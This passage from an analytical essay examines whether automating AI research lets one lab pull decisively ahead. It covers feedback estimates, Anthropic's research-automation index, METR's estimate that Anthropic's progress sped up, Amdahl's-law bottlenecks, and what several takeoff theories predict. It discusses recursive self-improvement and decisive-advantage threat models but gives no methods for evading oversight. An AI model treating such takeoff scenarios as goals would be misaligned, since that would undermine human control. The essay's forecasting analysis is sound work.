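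If the product is more than 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more staff or computing power from outside. The return to research is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch index, so the product reaches 1 if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive.

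The actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The feedback is then a little under 0.6.

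For two isolated labs with equal resources, a value below 1 would mean that the capability gap shrinks. On this estimate, AI's help with research is not yet strong enough by itself to make leads grow. The estimate is very rough, though. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. But they also think the effect of each extra point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 could be well below the current value.

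METR (2026), a July note by two of the paper's authors, says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It also explains that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" is confusing because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. A lab could therefore announce that recursive self-improvement has begun whether its lead is large or small.

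Revenue could widen a lab's lead even if ideas spread freely. In an extended version of the model, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can describe one company as well as a whole economy. Competitors could copy a published algorithm but would still have to pay for their own data centres. A lead gained this way would fit Hanson's "resource variance" and "cumulative advantage" better than Yudkowsky's small change in design.

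The growth might also be temporary, or hard to see from outside. AI may be good at improving only some parts of the training process. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, no AI can make it more than twice as efficient. A lab could then lead for a few months, until rivals made the same improvement. AI might also get much better at research tasks that are easy to check while improving more slowly at everything else. An index that averages many skills would understate that kind of lead.

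### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of the task while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

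This is a large change in six months, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* calls the index a prototype and says Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records. The index also covers only Anthropic, so we can't use it to compare how much Anthropic and its rivals have automated. As CSET says, outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

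A November 2026 report from METR is more useful because it estimates speed. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from August to October and saw internal data, including results for unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, they found that Anthropic had progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and their wider range, which allows for other uncertainties, was 1.3 to 3. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to using AI in research and said that growth in computing power did not explain it.

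If Anthropic had kept up 1.9 times the old pace for a year while an equally good rival stayed at the old pace, the rival would have finished the year almost eleven months behind. But OpenAI was slightly ahead in September 2026, and Anthropic's lead in November amounted to a little over four months. Either OpenAI sped up too, most of Anthropic's speed-up came late in the year, or the 1.9 estimate is too high.

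There is some evidence that OpenAI sped up. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If both labs are automating research at about the same rate, progress can accelerate without either lab pulling far ahead.

The gaps on Epoch's index also show no clear trend so far. The top model led the best model from any other company by 7.5 points in December 2024 and by 5 points in November 2026. We would expect this if automated research were helping the leading labs about equally or had not yet made much difference. But a lead that came from automated research would probably appear first in unreleased models, which the index mostly leaves out.

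The METR estimate has several weaknesses. Diario Popular reports that it relies on Anthropic's index of benchmarks, which covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than usual.

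Staff opinions can't make up for the missing evidence. In informal polls in October, some employees said the latest model made them up to twelve times as fast. This is higher than METR's 1.9 partly because a researcher's work is only one input to progress, but people may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI had fully automated it.

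ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish giving one reason for the redactions, which is that revealing what was behind the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. He evidently thinks rivals could copy at least some of it. If they find out what was behind the speed-up, its effect on Anthropic's lead may be brief, as it was when other labs learned to train reasoning models. If they don't, more of Anthropic's progress will come from its own secrets, the condition Kokotajlo identified for a lasting lead.

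### Why leads might grow late

People still limit how fast these labs can work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become Anthropic's bottleneck by June 2026. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

The Next Web's article compares the review bottleneck to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a whole process gets when only part of it speeds up. If AI does a fraction *f* of the research instantly and people do the rest at the same speed as before, research becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. The next table compares two labs whose values of *f* differ by five percentage points.

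| Share of research that AI does | Speed compared with no AI | Advantage of the more automated lab |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 1.25 and 1.33 times | 7% |
| 50% and 55% | 2 and 2.2 times | 11% |
| 90% and 95% | 10 and 20 times | 100% |
| 94% and 99% | 17 and 100 times | 500% |

A small difference in automation hardly matters at first, but it can decide which lab leads when very little human work is left. This is the best argument that today's close rivalry is weak evidence about takeoff. Two labs could automate their research at about the same pace for years, until one removed its last bottleneck and pulled ahead.

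But the calculation counts only human work. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a lab with a thousand times as many AI researchers may not have a thousand times as many chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to estimate how easily research labour can replace experimental computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its findings as inconclusive. If computing power is hard to replace, the fully automated lab would soon have to wait for its experiments, and its rivals would have more time to catch up.

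### What each theory predicts next

Yudkowsky's theory allows close rivalry until an AI can redesign itself, after which one project should pull ahead of the others. There would be strong evidence against the theory if AI did nearly all the research at several labs, their systems surpassed the smartest humans, and progress stayed smooth for years with the labs still only months apart. He ruled out such smooth progress in 2008. A lab that stayed ahead only because it had more money would be weak support for the theory, since his argument was about improvements that build on one another.

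Bostrom's theory gives a forecast only when we add an estimate of how long takeoff will last. A lab with a four-month lead would finish a three-month takeoff alone but have rivals throughout a three-year one, so the pace of progress matters as much as the gap between labs. Government intervention, which he thought likely, could lengthen the lead or end it.

Christiano's theory implies that the world economy will grow much faster before any lab gets far enough ahead to dominate it. There is little sign of such growth yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The lack of faster growth does not contradict Christiano's theory while no lab is dominant. But if one lab suddenly became far more powerful than the rest while the world economy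 was still growing at 3% a year, that would be strong evidence against it.

If Hanson is right, improvements from automated research will leak or be sold as earlier ones were, and the leaders will remain within about a year of each other. The number of competitive suppliers should also grow as the technology matures. The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier is a convenient measure of how quickly improvements spread. It has recently grown by about a month, which is too little to mean much, but a lag of a year or more would count against Hanson, especially if only one or two companies were left at the frontier.

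Drexler expected AI research to become automated a bit at a time, with people still directing it, and Anthropic's figures fit this well. Tens of thousands of AI agents work on Anthropic's research, but none of the work it measured is fully autonomous. However, the agents mostly run on a few general models, which is less like the varied collection of services he had in mind. His theory predicts that sets of tools under human direction will continue to do research at least as well as a single agent with its own long-term goals.
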